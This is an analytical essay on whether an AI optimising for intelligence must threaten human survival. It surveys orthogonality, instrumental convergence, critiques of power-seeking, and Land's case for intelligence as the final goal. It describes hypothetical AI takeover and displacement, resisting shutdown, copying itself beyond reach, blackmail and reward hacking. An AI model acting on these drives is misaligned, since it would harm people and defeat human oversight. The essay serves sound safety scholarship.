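# Whether optimising for intelligence must conflict with the survival of a biological species

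## What the question asks, and the ideas needed to answer it

Whether optimising for intelligence must conflict with the survival of a biological species is a question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, though answers also draw on ecology, economics and the study of evolution. A machine that keeps adding computing capacity on a planet where people live uses more land and power and gives off more heat as it grows. People also need land, for living on and growing food, as well as energy and a climate they can tolerate. There may be enough for both for a long while. Whether this lasts depends on how much capacity the machine adds, what (if anything) stops it, and whether it can find land and power that people do not need.

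Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a more extreme version of this case. Someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. The idea may come from Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* credits him with a version in which the machine takes over only the Earth's resources, to build supercomputers. In both versions, the AI was asked only for a proof, and nobody wanted a more intelligent machine or intended any deaths.

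"Intelligence" needs a definition that fits machines as well as animals. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared ten definitions by psychologists and kept what these had in common: an individual deals with an environment, does well or badly at something there, and has to learn because it cannot fully know the environment in advance. Their definition is, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They call anything that receives signals from its surroundings and acts on them an agent. The definition does not specify the goal or mention survival. In discussing tests for animals, Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Intelligence and persistence are therefore separate quantities, and only the biological record can show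 how closely they are correlated in living species.

Intelligence is also separate from hardware. Legg and Hutter treat it as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, so a machine could become more intelligent by running a better algorithm on the processors it already has. The planet in the opening case gets crowded only if the gains come from more hardware, or if the machine uses them for something that takes up room. Any argument for conflict relies heavily on the physical assumption that at least one of these conditions holds.

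### What does the optimising

To optimise for intelligence is to push it upward. Quite different things can do the pushing.

The theorem-proving machine's final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, is the proof. More intelligence is an instrumental goal, which the machine pursues because it helps with another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) expects many kinds of agent to have this instrumental goal, since better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, but he also gives reasons why an agent might not bother. Gaining intelligence takes time, effort and storage, and an agent with reliable expert advice may need little of its own. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for good and then digests part of its brain. He makes an exception for an agent with fairly unbounded goals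 and a chance to become the first superintelligence (a mind that reasons far better than any human). Such an agent would have strong reason to seek more intelligence, because that position might let it shape the future as it prefers.

Outside that special case, an agent has reason to stop increasing its intelligence once a further gain would hinder its goal more than help it. Harm to people nearby affects that stopping point only if the agent's goal involves them, or if they can respond in ways that hinder that goal.

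An agent could instead have more intelligence as its final goal, as in the philosopher Nick Land's view that intelligence itself is the final goal. Such an agent would keep seeking intelligence even with no theorem left to prove. Unless its goal has a ceiling, it would have no reason to stop, because it has no other purpose that the search could harm. It might still show some restraint, since an agent that used up its planet early could end with less intelligence than one that used its resources more slowly.

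Or there may be no agent with any such goal. Firms buy the system that does the work better, firms with worse systems lose customers, and after some years more intelligent systems are widespread, although nobody set out to make anything more intelligent. This is a selection pressure, which makes some variants last and spread because of a trait, whether or not anyone wants that trait to spread. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how such a process could go badly for people. Institutions hand over one decision after another because an automated system looks more capable, efficient or reliable. Each handover may be reasonable, but together they can weaken the institutions through which people contest decisions or change course.

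The answer may differ for each of these. When intelligence is a means, the answer depends largely on the final goal and on how much intelligence that goal can use. When intelligence is an agent's final goal, no further goal limits how much it seeks, so the limits would have to come from its surroundings. Under competition, the rules of the contest matter most. A designer cannot ensure the outcome by giving one machine better goals, because a rival without those goals may take its place.

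### In what sense a species has interests

The other side of the supposed conflict is a species. A species such as *Homo sapiens* does not deliberate or have preferences, although individual people do. A species' preservation interest is what it needs to persist: a viable population, a habitat and the resources to reproduce.

Philosophers dispute whether even this counts as an interest. Lawrence Johnson has argued that a species is a living individual with interests of its own, beyond those of its members. Sandler and Crane (2006), in *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species*, agree that a species is an individual, meaning a concrete thing that persists through time and has organisms as its parts. But they point out that a Styrofoam cup is an individual too, and they doubt that something as loosely organised as a species is alive in a way that gives it interests. If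 it has any, they think these are minimal: maintaining populations of reproducing organisms, propagating itself and adapting to evolutionary pressures. Animal Ethics' *Why we should give moral consideration to individuals rather than species* goes further and treats a species as an abstract entity without experiences, so nobody can wrong it as they can wrong an animal.

Most of this dispute can stay open here, because the moral question of whether anyone owes a species anything is separate from the biological question of what it needs to survive. Someone who thinks that species have no interests can read "preservation interest" as shorthand for those needs without changing the question about the machine. However, Sandler and Crane note that a species has to change to last, so its preservation cannot mean keeping it exactly as it is.

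The survival of the species is also different from the welfare of living people. Sandler and Crane point out that a wolf flourishes by running in a pack and avoiding injury, while the species *Canis lupus* does neither. For humans, either could occur without the other. A small breeding population on a reserve might keep *Homo sapiens* in existence after everyone else had died. Or everyone alive might live long and comfortably but have no children, and the species would end without anyone having suffered for it.

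A third possibility is that machines could preserve human languages, music and mathematics on a planet with no humans. Sienicki and Sienicki note that some analyses of the long-term future include civilisations carried on by human descendants or other successors, so the disappearance of the species is a different claim from the loss of humanity's future potential. Someone who cares mainly about human culture may regard such a future as a success, but the species would still be extinct, and defending that outcome does not show that the interest in preserving the species has been met.

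Two further terms describe losses that can fall short of extinction. Displacement is a species' loss of resources or place to another user. It ranges in severity from losing a valley to going extinct. Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of the ability to shape its own future. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people could be numerous and materially prosperous yet permanently disempowered.

They also insist that the steps between these outcomes need separate arguments. Global disruption does not imply the collapse of civilisation, and collapse does not imply extinction, because human populations live far apart, depend on infrastructure to different degrees and can sometimes adapt. A population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct. Anyone who argues from computing capacity to the end of the species therefore has to establish each step, and it is much harder to show that a machine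 would take all the land than that it would take a great deal of it.

### Orthogonality, instrumental convergence and indifference

Bostrom's paper contains the two theses on which most of the later argument rests. One is the orthogonality thesis, which is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. A superb planner might have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent whatever goal one likes would be easy in practice. A superintelligence that values human welfare is also possible, so the thesis does not by itself imply any conflict. It does rule out assuming that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be benevolent just because it is intelligent.

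In the paperclip scenario, a machine converts the Earth and its people into paperclips. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls this highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values.

Armstrong offers a friendlier correction in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He defends a narrower thesis and concedes that the original, "taken literally, is false", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent whose goal is to be much less efficient, for example, will not stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it became intelligent. Armstrong therefore leaves out goals of this type, along with goals so complex that they would cripple the agent. His restriction also excludes an agent whose final goal is more intelligence. Such an agent may well be possible, but its goal and its level of intelligence are not independent,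 since an agent with this goal and little intelligence will become more intelligent as soon as it can.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same instrumental goals. In Bostrom's wording, attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", which makes them "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". A similar list was already in print. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, described a set of "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. The two lists match fairly well:

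| Omohundro's drives | Bostrom's convergent instrumental values |
|---|---|
| Self-knowledge and self-improvement | Cognitive enhancement |
| Clear goals in the form of a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), and roughly rational economic behaviour | No separate entry |
| Protection of the utility function, and of the means of measuring it, from tampering | Goal-content integrity |
| Self-protection | Self-preservation |
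| Acquisition of resources and their efficient use | Resource acquisition; technological perfection |

Omohundro (2008) argues that a system has strong reason to look for ways to improve its own software and hardware, because a good change benefits the system over its entire future. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) uses a chess robot to illustrate the pursuit of resources. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals to acquire more of both. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug. He observes that people do not normally have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so serves many of their goals.

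Indifference means giving an outcome no weight for or against, whereas hostility gives harm a positive weight. Sienicki and Sienicki's central thesis is that catastrophe requires neither hostility nor an intention to harm. An indifferent machine would take a farmer's field because processors fit on it. A machine that cared slightly about humans could behave in much the same way. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that counts human disempowerment as bad but not nearly bad enough, and another that values some goal so highly that success outweighs the loss. He doubts that people will build such agents, but his cases show that an agent can have some concern for humans without having enough to protect them.

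### Necessary, likely or possible

People who say that intelligence and human survival conflict may be making any of three claims, and evidence for the weakest is often mistaken for evidence for the strongest.

One claim is that the conflict is necessary, so that anything optimising for intelligence, in any setting, must sooner or later act against the surrounding species' interest in survival. A single counterexample would refute this claim, and Bostrom does not make it. He allows that people might arrange a situation in which an agent best reaches its own goal by promoting human welfare, but he worries that the situation may change. An agent that calculates the decimals of pi will stop cooperating with the human species if it comes to expect more decimals from destroying it. He also grants that agents may not find expansion worthwhile if they lack easy ways to gather resources or have rivals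 of similar power.

A weaker claim is that conflict is likely by default, meaning that it happens unless somebody prevents it. Omohundro's drives have this form, since he defines them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". But "default" could refer to most of the goals a mind could have or to most of the systems people will actually build, and these are very different groups. Armstrong expects real designers to aim for a narrow range of possible goals, though they may miss it. A result about most possible goals applies to real machines only with a further argument about how those machines get their goals.

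The weakest claim is that conflict is possible under some conditions. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of the language model OLMo-3, treats instrumental convergence in a similar way, as a thesis about what may be useful to capable, goal-directed systems in certain circumstances. The possibility of conflict is hard to deny, but people can easily underrate its importance. If the conditions are common, or if competition tends to produce them, that possibility may be reason enough to worry about a species' survival.

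Thorstad draws another distinction, which applies whichever of these claims is at stake. Bostrom's formulation conflates the claim that certain things would help with many goals with the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The pursuit of power is also not enough for disaster. Agents would have to pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded, and extinction would require still more. In the opening case, more processors could be useful to the machine without the machine installing them, and the species is in danger only if the machine keeps installing them until people have nowhere left to live.

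## The argument that an indifferent system would displace humans

The machine in the Riemann hypothesis story kills everyone without wanting anyone dead. The reasoning behind stories of this kind comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A system has a final goal that gives humans no weight, for or against.
2. More resources and fewer obstacles would help the system reach that goal.
3. Humans use resources that the system could use, and they can interfere with what it does.
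4. The system is able to take the resources and stop the interference.
5. So the system displaces humans.

None of the premises involves malice, and the premise about the goal rules it out. The premises about resources and interference would be just as true of a system that was fond of people, because land is useful and operators can try to switch the system off regardless of how it feels about them. The remaining premise is only about the system's abilities.

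Bostrom supplies much of the support for this argument. His orthogonality thesis implies that an indifferent system is possible. Instrumental convergence, like Omohundro's drives towards resources and self-protection, explains why such a system would seek more resources and fewer obstacles. Bostrom argues that even a system with a modest goal could have reason to seek more than a modest share, because mature technology would let it use matter, space and energy to serve almost any goal. It could use them to run faster or for longer, make backups or build defences.

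His example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but an agent that maximises its expected success will keep checking as long as it gives up nothing it values and has nothing better to do. Similarly, an agent that cares only about its home planet could have reason to gather resources from other stars to calculate better uses for the planet and to defend it.

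Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the argument furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title states their conclusion. Francis Heylighen summarises their reasoning, which he rejects, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. In his summary, a superintelligent AI would seek power and resources to achieve whatever goal it had. That goal would be unlikely to match human goals perfectly, so the AI would eventually treat people as obstacles, and by then it would be powerful enough to kill them.

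Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow. A system may be able to take a farmer's field and have a use for it, yet do better by renting the field or building somewhere else. The argument also needs the premise that displacing people serves the system's goal better than any alternative, and that the system will act accordingly. Most critics attack this unstated premise or doubt that anyone will build a system so indifferent to people.

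### Side effects and obstacles

People could die because a system takes the resources they use, or because it removes them as obstacles. Bostrom mentions both possibilities in a footnote, writing that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources".

People can die as a side effect when the system takes land, energy or matter that they depend on, even if it has no beliefs about people at all. The theorem-proving machine might cover farmland with processors or warm the air until crops fail, and the deaths would play no part in its plan. Removing people as an obstacle is deliberate, though it still requires no ill will. The machine predicts that its operators might switch it off before the proof is complete, so it acts to stop them as part of its plan.

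An indifferent system might kill people as a side effect of using resources, or to stop them from obstructing it. The two cases differ in when people would be in danger and what could protect them. Side effects grow with the system's use of resources, so they would probably become deadly only after it had expanded a long way. People would not be safe just because they posed no threat, although plentiful energy elsewhere might protect them. That energy would not protect them from a system that wanted to remove obstacles. Such a system would have most reason to act early, while people could still stop it, and the better their chances of stopping it, the stronger that reason would be.

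A system might also end human interference without killing anyone, by taking control of its own power supply, copying itself to places nobody can reach, or persuading its operators to leave it running. If this loss of control were permanent and general enough, humanity would be disempowered, but the species could survive. The worry about interference therefore supports a prediction of disempowerment much better than one of extinction. Predicting extinction requires a further assumption, either that killing people would be easier or more reliable than the alternatives, or that the system would later need the resources that keep them alive.

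### How much power an agent would seek

Thorstad distinguishes three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that power and similar things would help with many goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents would be likely to pursue these things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Most people pursue some money, but hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they would fail if they tried, but also because most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

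Each claim needs different evidence. To support Goal Realization, it is enough to show that power helps achieve various goals. For Goal Pursuit, one has to know what else the agent values, because pursuing power may damage its other goals. For the catastrophic claim, one also has to know where the agent would stop. Bostrom's paperclip maker, with its endless checking, addresses this point, but the argument works only if the agent loses nothing it values by carrying on. An agent that gave human lives even moderate weight would lose something. Anyone who uses the example to predict a catastrophe therefore has to explain why real systems would be indifferent, or nearly indifferent, to people.

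The usual explanation is misalignment, in which a system ends up with goals that its developers did not intend or that people would not want. Thorstad agrees that this happens. In one of his examples, designers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected the keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

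However, misalignment comes in degrees. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would hardly threaten anyone. Thorstad thinks a system would cause a catastrophe only if it gave far too little weight to human disempowerment, or far too much to something else. He says that no known case of a system pursuing the wrong goal in new surroundings is nearly this severe, and that many of the cases involve very simple systems. Informal arguments that an indifferent system would displace humans have persuaded few sceptics, which is partly why some researchers have tried to prove theorems about power-seeking.

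Thorstad also doubts that a highly capable system would take its instructions so literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and within weeks has given every living person tumours to run medical trials on them. Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he calls far from the best. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it answered no, explaining that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. He also asked about collecting keys and leaving the chests shut, and it replied that this would be a poor strategy because the game gives points for opened chests.

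These answers count against one version of the worry, in which a system causes a disaster because it fails to recognise the unstated limits on a request to cure cancer. That is hard to believe of a system that can state those limits when asked. But two exchanges with one model are a small sample. In both, Thorstad described the bad plan himself and asked the model to evaluate it, which does not test what the model would do if it had a laboratory and a deadline. The question about keys also cannot show which goal a model would learn if trained in that game.

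A system with dangerous goals might give the same answers. Thorstad notes earlier in the paper that a system that wanted to disempower humans would not help itself by telling them. A system can also understand a harm without giving it any weight. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a machine could explain perfectly why mass infection is wrong and cause it anyway. The refusals are some evidence that training gives language models a disposition to avoid such harms as well as an understanding of them. Tests of how models act when a harmful step would help them finish a task are better evidence.

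### Trade instead of conquest

A system that needs land could buy it, since people will often sell what they own for something they would rather have. Fighting uses a lot of resources, and an indifferent system has no reason to waste them. It might therefore obey the law and trade with people because that would be the most efficient way to achieve its goals.

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest treating AI systems as partners and giving them rights as a safety measure. They think AI systems may be more likely to reach a peaceful arrangement with people who do this than with people who try to dominate them. Bostrom describes one way an agent could make itself a reliable partner. If others would otherwise refuse to deal with it, the agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let them verify the change.

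The reply is that an indifferent system will trade only while trade serves its goals better than force. In their response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues note that deterrence helps keep the peace between states because each can damage the other. They doubt that humans could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. If nobody could enforce the law, a system indifferent to people would have no reason to obey it for their sake. Greater intelligence could make both trade and conquest easier, so it does not determine which the system would choose. It is also uncertain whether people could earn enough to live on alongside much more productive machines. That depends on the economics of shared resources.

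Bostrom's suggestion about commitments might still hold after a shift in power, because an agent that valued keeping its word for its own sake would keep it even when it no longer needed partners. But if it had promised to leave people enough to live on, its goals would give their survival some weight, at least indirectly, so it would no longer be the indifferent system of the original argument.

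Several AI systems of similar strength might also restrain one another. Cappelen and colleagues consider a population of AIs, some of which share human values, that bargain instead of fighting. The friendly systems would then obtain part of the available resources, and humanity could survive on that part. They add that this might fail if the AIs fight after all, if the unfriendly ones can easily destroy humanity even with friendly ones present, or if the friendly ones are less capable and so bargain from a weaker position. The prospect of trade is therefore a good reason to reject the claim that conflict is inevitable, but it offers much less protection if one system becomes far stronger than everyone else.

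### A very small concern for humans

A strictly indifferent AI would give human survival no weight at all. An AI with even a slight preference for keeping people alive might do so once it commanded the resources of a solar system, since people would need only a tiny part of them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued this in 2023 in the discussion of Soares's online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* He thought it plausible that an AI would care a little about the people already alive, and that this might be enough for it to spare them. But he thought many people might still die during an AI takeover.

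Soares answers that the AI would have to care about the right thing. Many preferences involving humans would not be best satisfied by people living lives they like. An AI with a mild taste for human conversation, for example, might prefer to simulate it. Yudkowsky gives a different reply in a 2024 essay, *The Sun Is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight*. He points out that a billionaire does not hand a stranger 77 dollars merely because he would never miss the money. Likewise, an AI with no wish to leave Earth the sunlight it needs would have no reason to do so merely because that is a very small share of the sun's output.

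Yudkowsky's reply is convincing against anyone who thinks an AI would spare humans just because doing so would take few resources, but it does not answer Christiano, whose AI has some preference for keeping people alive. They disagree about whether training would produce such a preference, and whether people would recognise what the AI preferred as their own survival.

Whether a small concern for people would be enough to protect them could also change over time. While an AI was competing for control and every resource mattered, its other goals could easily outweigh that concern. Cappelen and colleagues think that once it had plenty and nobody could threaten it, the only drawback of keeping people alive would be the resources they used, and it might let them live in something like a wildlife refuge. *Homo sapiens* could then be preserved while humanity was permanently disempowered. Cappelen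 and colleagues hesitate to call this survival, because people might have so little freedom.

They are less hopeful about an AI that still wants the resources. In their response to critics, they ask why competition that had driven an AI to reduce people to bare subsistence would stop there rather than continue until people went extinct.

### Whether an intelligent agent would question its goal

It may seem that a mind intelligent enough to take over the world would also realise that making paperclips is not a worthwhile goal. Müller and Cannon develop this thought in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (published in the philosophy journal *Ratio* in 2022). They argue that the usual case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will surpass people and escape their control relies on general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to think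 about which goals are worth having. The orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. The argument is invalid if it switches between these senses, and they think at least one of its premises is false if it keeps to one. They accept that a purely instrumental AI could still cause great damage if people designed or used it badly.

Bostrom had already defined intelligence as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He argues that this skill can exist without good judgement about ends, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, and so would rather suffer agony on a future Tuesday than mild pain on any other day. This preference may well be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. Bostrom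 also argues that even if there are moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a system might lack the ability to understand them fully and still be very good at achieving its goals.

One possible reply to Müller and Cannon is that a system that could predict its opponents, write software and design weapons better than any human would be dangerous however well it reflected on its goals. For their objection to hold, they would have to show that no system could become so capable across so many fields without also becoming able and willing to revise its final goals.

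An agent that can think about a goal may still not be inclined to change it, because it will judge any change by the goals it has now. If it wants paperclips, it can foresee that losing this desire would probably lead to fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to keep the desire. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity, and he allows for exceptions. An agent might have a final goal of becoming compassionate, for example, or might drop a part of its goals that took a lot of storage and would hardly ever affect a decision. People change their goals too, as when someone decides to have a child they expect to come to love for its own sake.

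Reflection could therefore change a machine's goals, but there is no particular reason to expect it to lead to concern for human welfare unless something in the machine already favours this. The objection makes it less certain that a superintelligent system would keep a foolish goal, but it does not make a safe new goal likely.

### Minds with many goals

Bostrom suggests that people often let their goals drift because they do not know precisely what those goals are. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen goes further and treats this imprecision as part of what makes living things intelligent. Evolution gave animals many partly independent mechanisms, such as pain, taste and fear, rather than a single score to maximise. These mechanisms respond to different aspects of a situation and often conflict, and each helps to stop the others from going to extremes. For example, a hungry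 person eats without restraint but, once less hungry, remembers wanting to lose weight.

Heylighen then argues that a mind with only one overriding goal could not cope with the real world. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and Heylighen assumes that a game lasts about 60 turns. This gives 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. An agent that had to work out how every possible action would affect its final total would face a far larger search. It needs intermediate values to judge what is relevant.

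The same difficulty affects the instrumental goal of removing obstacles. A paperclip maker that tried to remove every obstacle would have to deal with rust, termites, nesting birds, sunspots and each human being, and some of its solutions would create new problems. Replacing wood with metal to stop termites, for instance, increases the risk of rust. Heylighen concludes that no agent, however intelligent, could achieve this goal.

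He thinks language models avoid the problem because they learn from human texts which next steps are plausible, and absorb human values in the process. A model asked to design a system that maximised paperclip production might come up with new materials and machinery, but he puts the probability that it would suggest human flesh as a raw material at zero, except perhaps if it had read about Bostrom's thought experiment.

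The chess calculation proves less than this, because an agent does not have to examine every sequence. Chess programs beat the best human players by looking a limited number of moves ahead and estimating how good the resulting positions are, and Heylighen himself describes shortcuts of this type. Similarly, a paperclip maker would not need a complete list of obstacles to notice that its operator was about to switch it off. It could deal with the threats it found and ignore other possible obstacles, such as sunspots.

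Having many goals does not guarantee that a system is safe for humans. It could have a thousand goals, none involving people, and use land and energy for all of them. Conflict between those goals might stop it from filling the planet with paperclips but still leave no room for humans. The objection that having many goals makes a system safer is stronger when a model has learned its values from people, because some of those values are likely to concern human welfare.

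One of Heylighen's own examples counts against his confidence. An AI trying to help a user who is about to lose their job might look for incriminating evidence about the user's boss and use it for blackmail. This system has no single overriding goal, yet it adopts a harmful instrumental goal in response to an ordinary request. Heylighen believes that developers can prevent such obvious wrongs by training models to reject them. A mixture of human-like values makes the paperclip story much less plausible for systems of this kind, but it doesn't ensure that they will put concern for people above the task whenever the two conflict.

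### Whether AI and human goals must conflict

In their original paper, Cappelen and colleagues approach the argument by asking how humanity might survive the next few thousand years, and they describe several "survival stories". Scientific barriers or a worldwide ban might prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. If neither does, powerful systems might have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would. By destruction they mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

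Survival through the systems' goals would require only what they call "AI indifference", meaning that a system has no goal of destroying humanity, even as a means to something else. This is a stronger condition than giving humans no weight, because a system that gave them no weight might still plan to get rid of them if they were in its way. An AI interested only in abstract mathematics, which it could study without affecting anyone, would meet both conditions.

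Cappelen and colleagues doubt that indifferent systems will be the norm. Companies want AI workers that promote the company's success, and since companies compete with one another, these workers will favour some people over others. Computing uses physical resources that people also need, and more capable organisms tend to use more of them. People intend to control AI systems, and the systems may resist even if none of their final goals concern humans. If an AI left the Earth in peace, developers would go back to work on one they could use.

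In *Defending Alignment*, a commentary in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Svarc accepts that AI and human goals may conflict, but denies that this makes the destruction of humanity likely. He compares AI systems with nation-states, which pursue long-term goals, favour their own citizens and come into serious conflict with other people. He argues that this alone does not show that states will destroy humanity. The argument would also need a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons together with facts about the psychology of those who control them.

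Svarc also doubts that instrumental convergence can fill the gap. A father needs some resources and power to look after his children, but gaining more is not always in his interests. Svarc argues that to reach their conclusion, Cappelen and colleagues would have to defend a much stronger claim, which he calls Instrumental Power Risk: for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best chance of getting what it wants overall is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity. This claim is very close to the premise missing from the numbered argument, and Svarc finds no defence of it in their paper.

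In their response, Cappelen and colleagues say they are sympathetic to both points. They meant their challenges as reasons to lower the probability that AI will have safe goals, not as proof that it will not. They add that nation-states, too, may well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction over thousands of years. They also suggest that instrumental convergence becomes more dangerous in a hostile environment. If people constantly destroy and replace AI systems, take their labour and frustrate most of their goals, those systems will have more reason to seek power and protect themselves.

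In the original paper, Cappelen and colleagues calculate the probability of destruction by multiplying together the chances that each of four routes to survival fails, given that the routes before it have failed. If each route has a 50% chance of success, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is one in ten thousand. These figures only illustrate the method. The result depends almost entirely on the assumptions about each route, which leaves much room for disagreement. Svarc objects that their arguments do not rule out a high chance of success for the route that relies on safe goals.

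None of this supports the claim that conflict is necessary. The AI that quietly studies mathematics is a counterexample, and it comes from people who take the danger seriously. The numbered argument shows that a system could displace humans without malice. It also makes displacement likely under demanding conditions: the system can always use more resources, gives people little or no weight, has no easier way to get what it wants, and faces nobody strong enough to stop it. Showing that conflict is likely by default would require showing that the systems people build will tend to meet these conditions. That would take evidence about how training shapes their goals and how power is divided among them, which the argument does not provide.

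## The argument that intelligence itself becomes the final goal

In the displacement argument, an indifferent machine uses intelligence to serve some other goal, such as making paperclips. The philosopher Nick Land thinks such a machine would come to pursue more intelligence for its own sake, or would lose to a machine that did. If he is right, the goal that designers choose matters much less than how an intelligence-seeking machine would treat people.

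Land developed this view in the 2010s in short posts on his blog *Xenosystems*, where he also wrote about neoreaction, a political movement hostile to democracy. Put in order, his argument runs as follows:

1. Almost any goal gives a capable agent Omohundro's drives, which include improving its own thinking.
2. In nature, whatever creatures want for its own sake began as something useful for another purpose.
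3. Greater intelligence helps with every other goal, and it also helps an agent become more intelligent still.
4. Systems that devote themselves to improving their intelligence outcompete systems that hold something back for another goal.
5. So the systems that last will have intelligence as their final goal, whatever their makers intended.

Malcolm Pollack, a blogger who rejects the conclusion, quotes the premise about nature in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017): "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." A terminal value is a final goal, and hypertrophy is overgrowth. Pollack thinks this may be true if nature is all there is. Altruism, loyalty and love helped social mammals pass on their genes, and people now value them without thinking about genes.

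However, the premise is not enough to support Land's conclusion. Loyalty and love may have grown out of useful traits and become ends in themselves. If means can become ends, evolution would be expected to produce many different ends, as it has, and the premise gives no reason to think that intelligence will prevail over the others. The premise also covers only goals that evolved. A programmer can give a chess program the goal of checkmate even though that goal never helped the program's ancestors to survive.

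Land then claims that Omohundro's drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", and that it is hopeless to look outside nature for higher ones. Pollack calls the second claim a statement of faith, since nobody knows that such a search must fail. He also points out that nobody would be obliged to side with intelligence even if Land's view of nature were correct. If the universe contains no higher purpose, people are free to choose their own goals, and Pollack might choose to promote the health and happiness of human societies.

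The argument therefore depends mostly on its premises about self-improvement and competition. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who posts under the name jessicata, discusses them in *Book review* (2024), a review of a collection of Land's posts. In one post, "Stupid Monsters", Land argues that an advanced intelligence has to work on itself, so it would examine its goals as well as its methods. His evidence is that evolution failed to make humans devote themselves to spreading their genes. Taylor notes that Yudkowsky uses the same failure to argue that aligning AI will be difficult.

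The example of contraception supports Yudkowsky's argument better than Land's. It shows that a selection process can produce a mind that doesn't share the goal the process was selecting for. But people usually use contraception because they want careers, sleep, money or a smaller family, not because they want to become more intelligent. These goals are about as varied as the ones Land expects intelligence to eliminate.

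### Gandhi and the pill

Writers on AI safety often illustrate goal-content integrity with a story about Gandhi. He refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it. Land thinks the story is too simple to help much. In "Will-to-Think", which Taylor considers probably Land's best essay on the subject, he replaces the pill with one that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values, perhaps radically, in ways he cannot predict. Only someone who had taken the pill would be intelligent enough to think the changes through.

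Land calls the desire to take this pill the will-to-think. He asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing, and holds that any answer except "no" contradicts itself. Someone who wonders whether to obey the will-to-think is already thinking, so a person who refuses after careful thought has relied on what they are refusing. He adds that if some people choose to think and others do not, what matters is which group wins.

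Taylor is inclined to take the pill. She argues that values nobody has reflected on are too vague to guide decisions about unfamiliar things, and asks which arrangement of stars into computing hardware a rabbit would prefer. A rabbit would have to think a lot before it could have any preference about this, and by then its values would no longer be a rabbit's. Humans are in a similar position regarding the distant future.

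But Gandhi could also look for a slower way to become more intelligent, one that let him stop and check what was happening to his values. He could first try to work out the difference between corrupting a value and correcting it. He can consistently trust careful thought and distrust a pill with unpredictable effects, because the pill, like a blow to the head, might change his values without giving him better reasons. Taylor replies that the pill is unrealistic but that hard thinking does change people's values, so nobody can become much wiser and be sure of keeping the values they started with. This is often true, although some people think hard about the foundations of ethics and conclude that they should keep the values they have.

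The story also differs from the case of AI because Gandhi survives taking the pill, though with new values. When a machine becomes more intelligent and displaces people, the machine gains the intelligence, not the people it displaces. Someone who would gladly take the pill could still object to being killed so that something else could take it.

### The 2026 version of the argument

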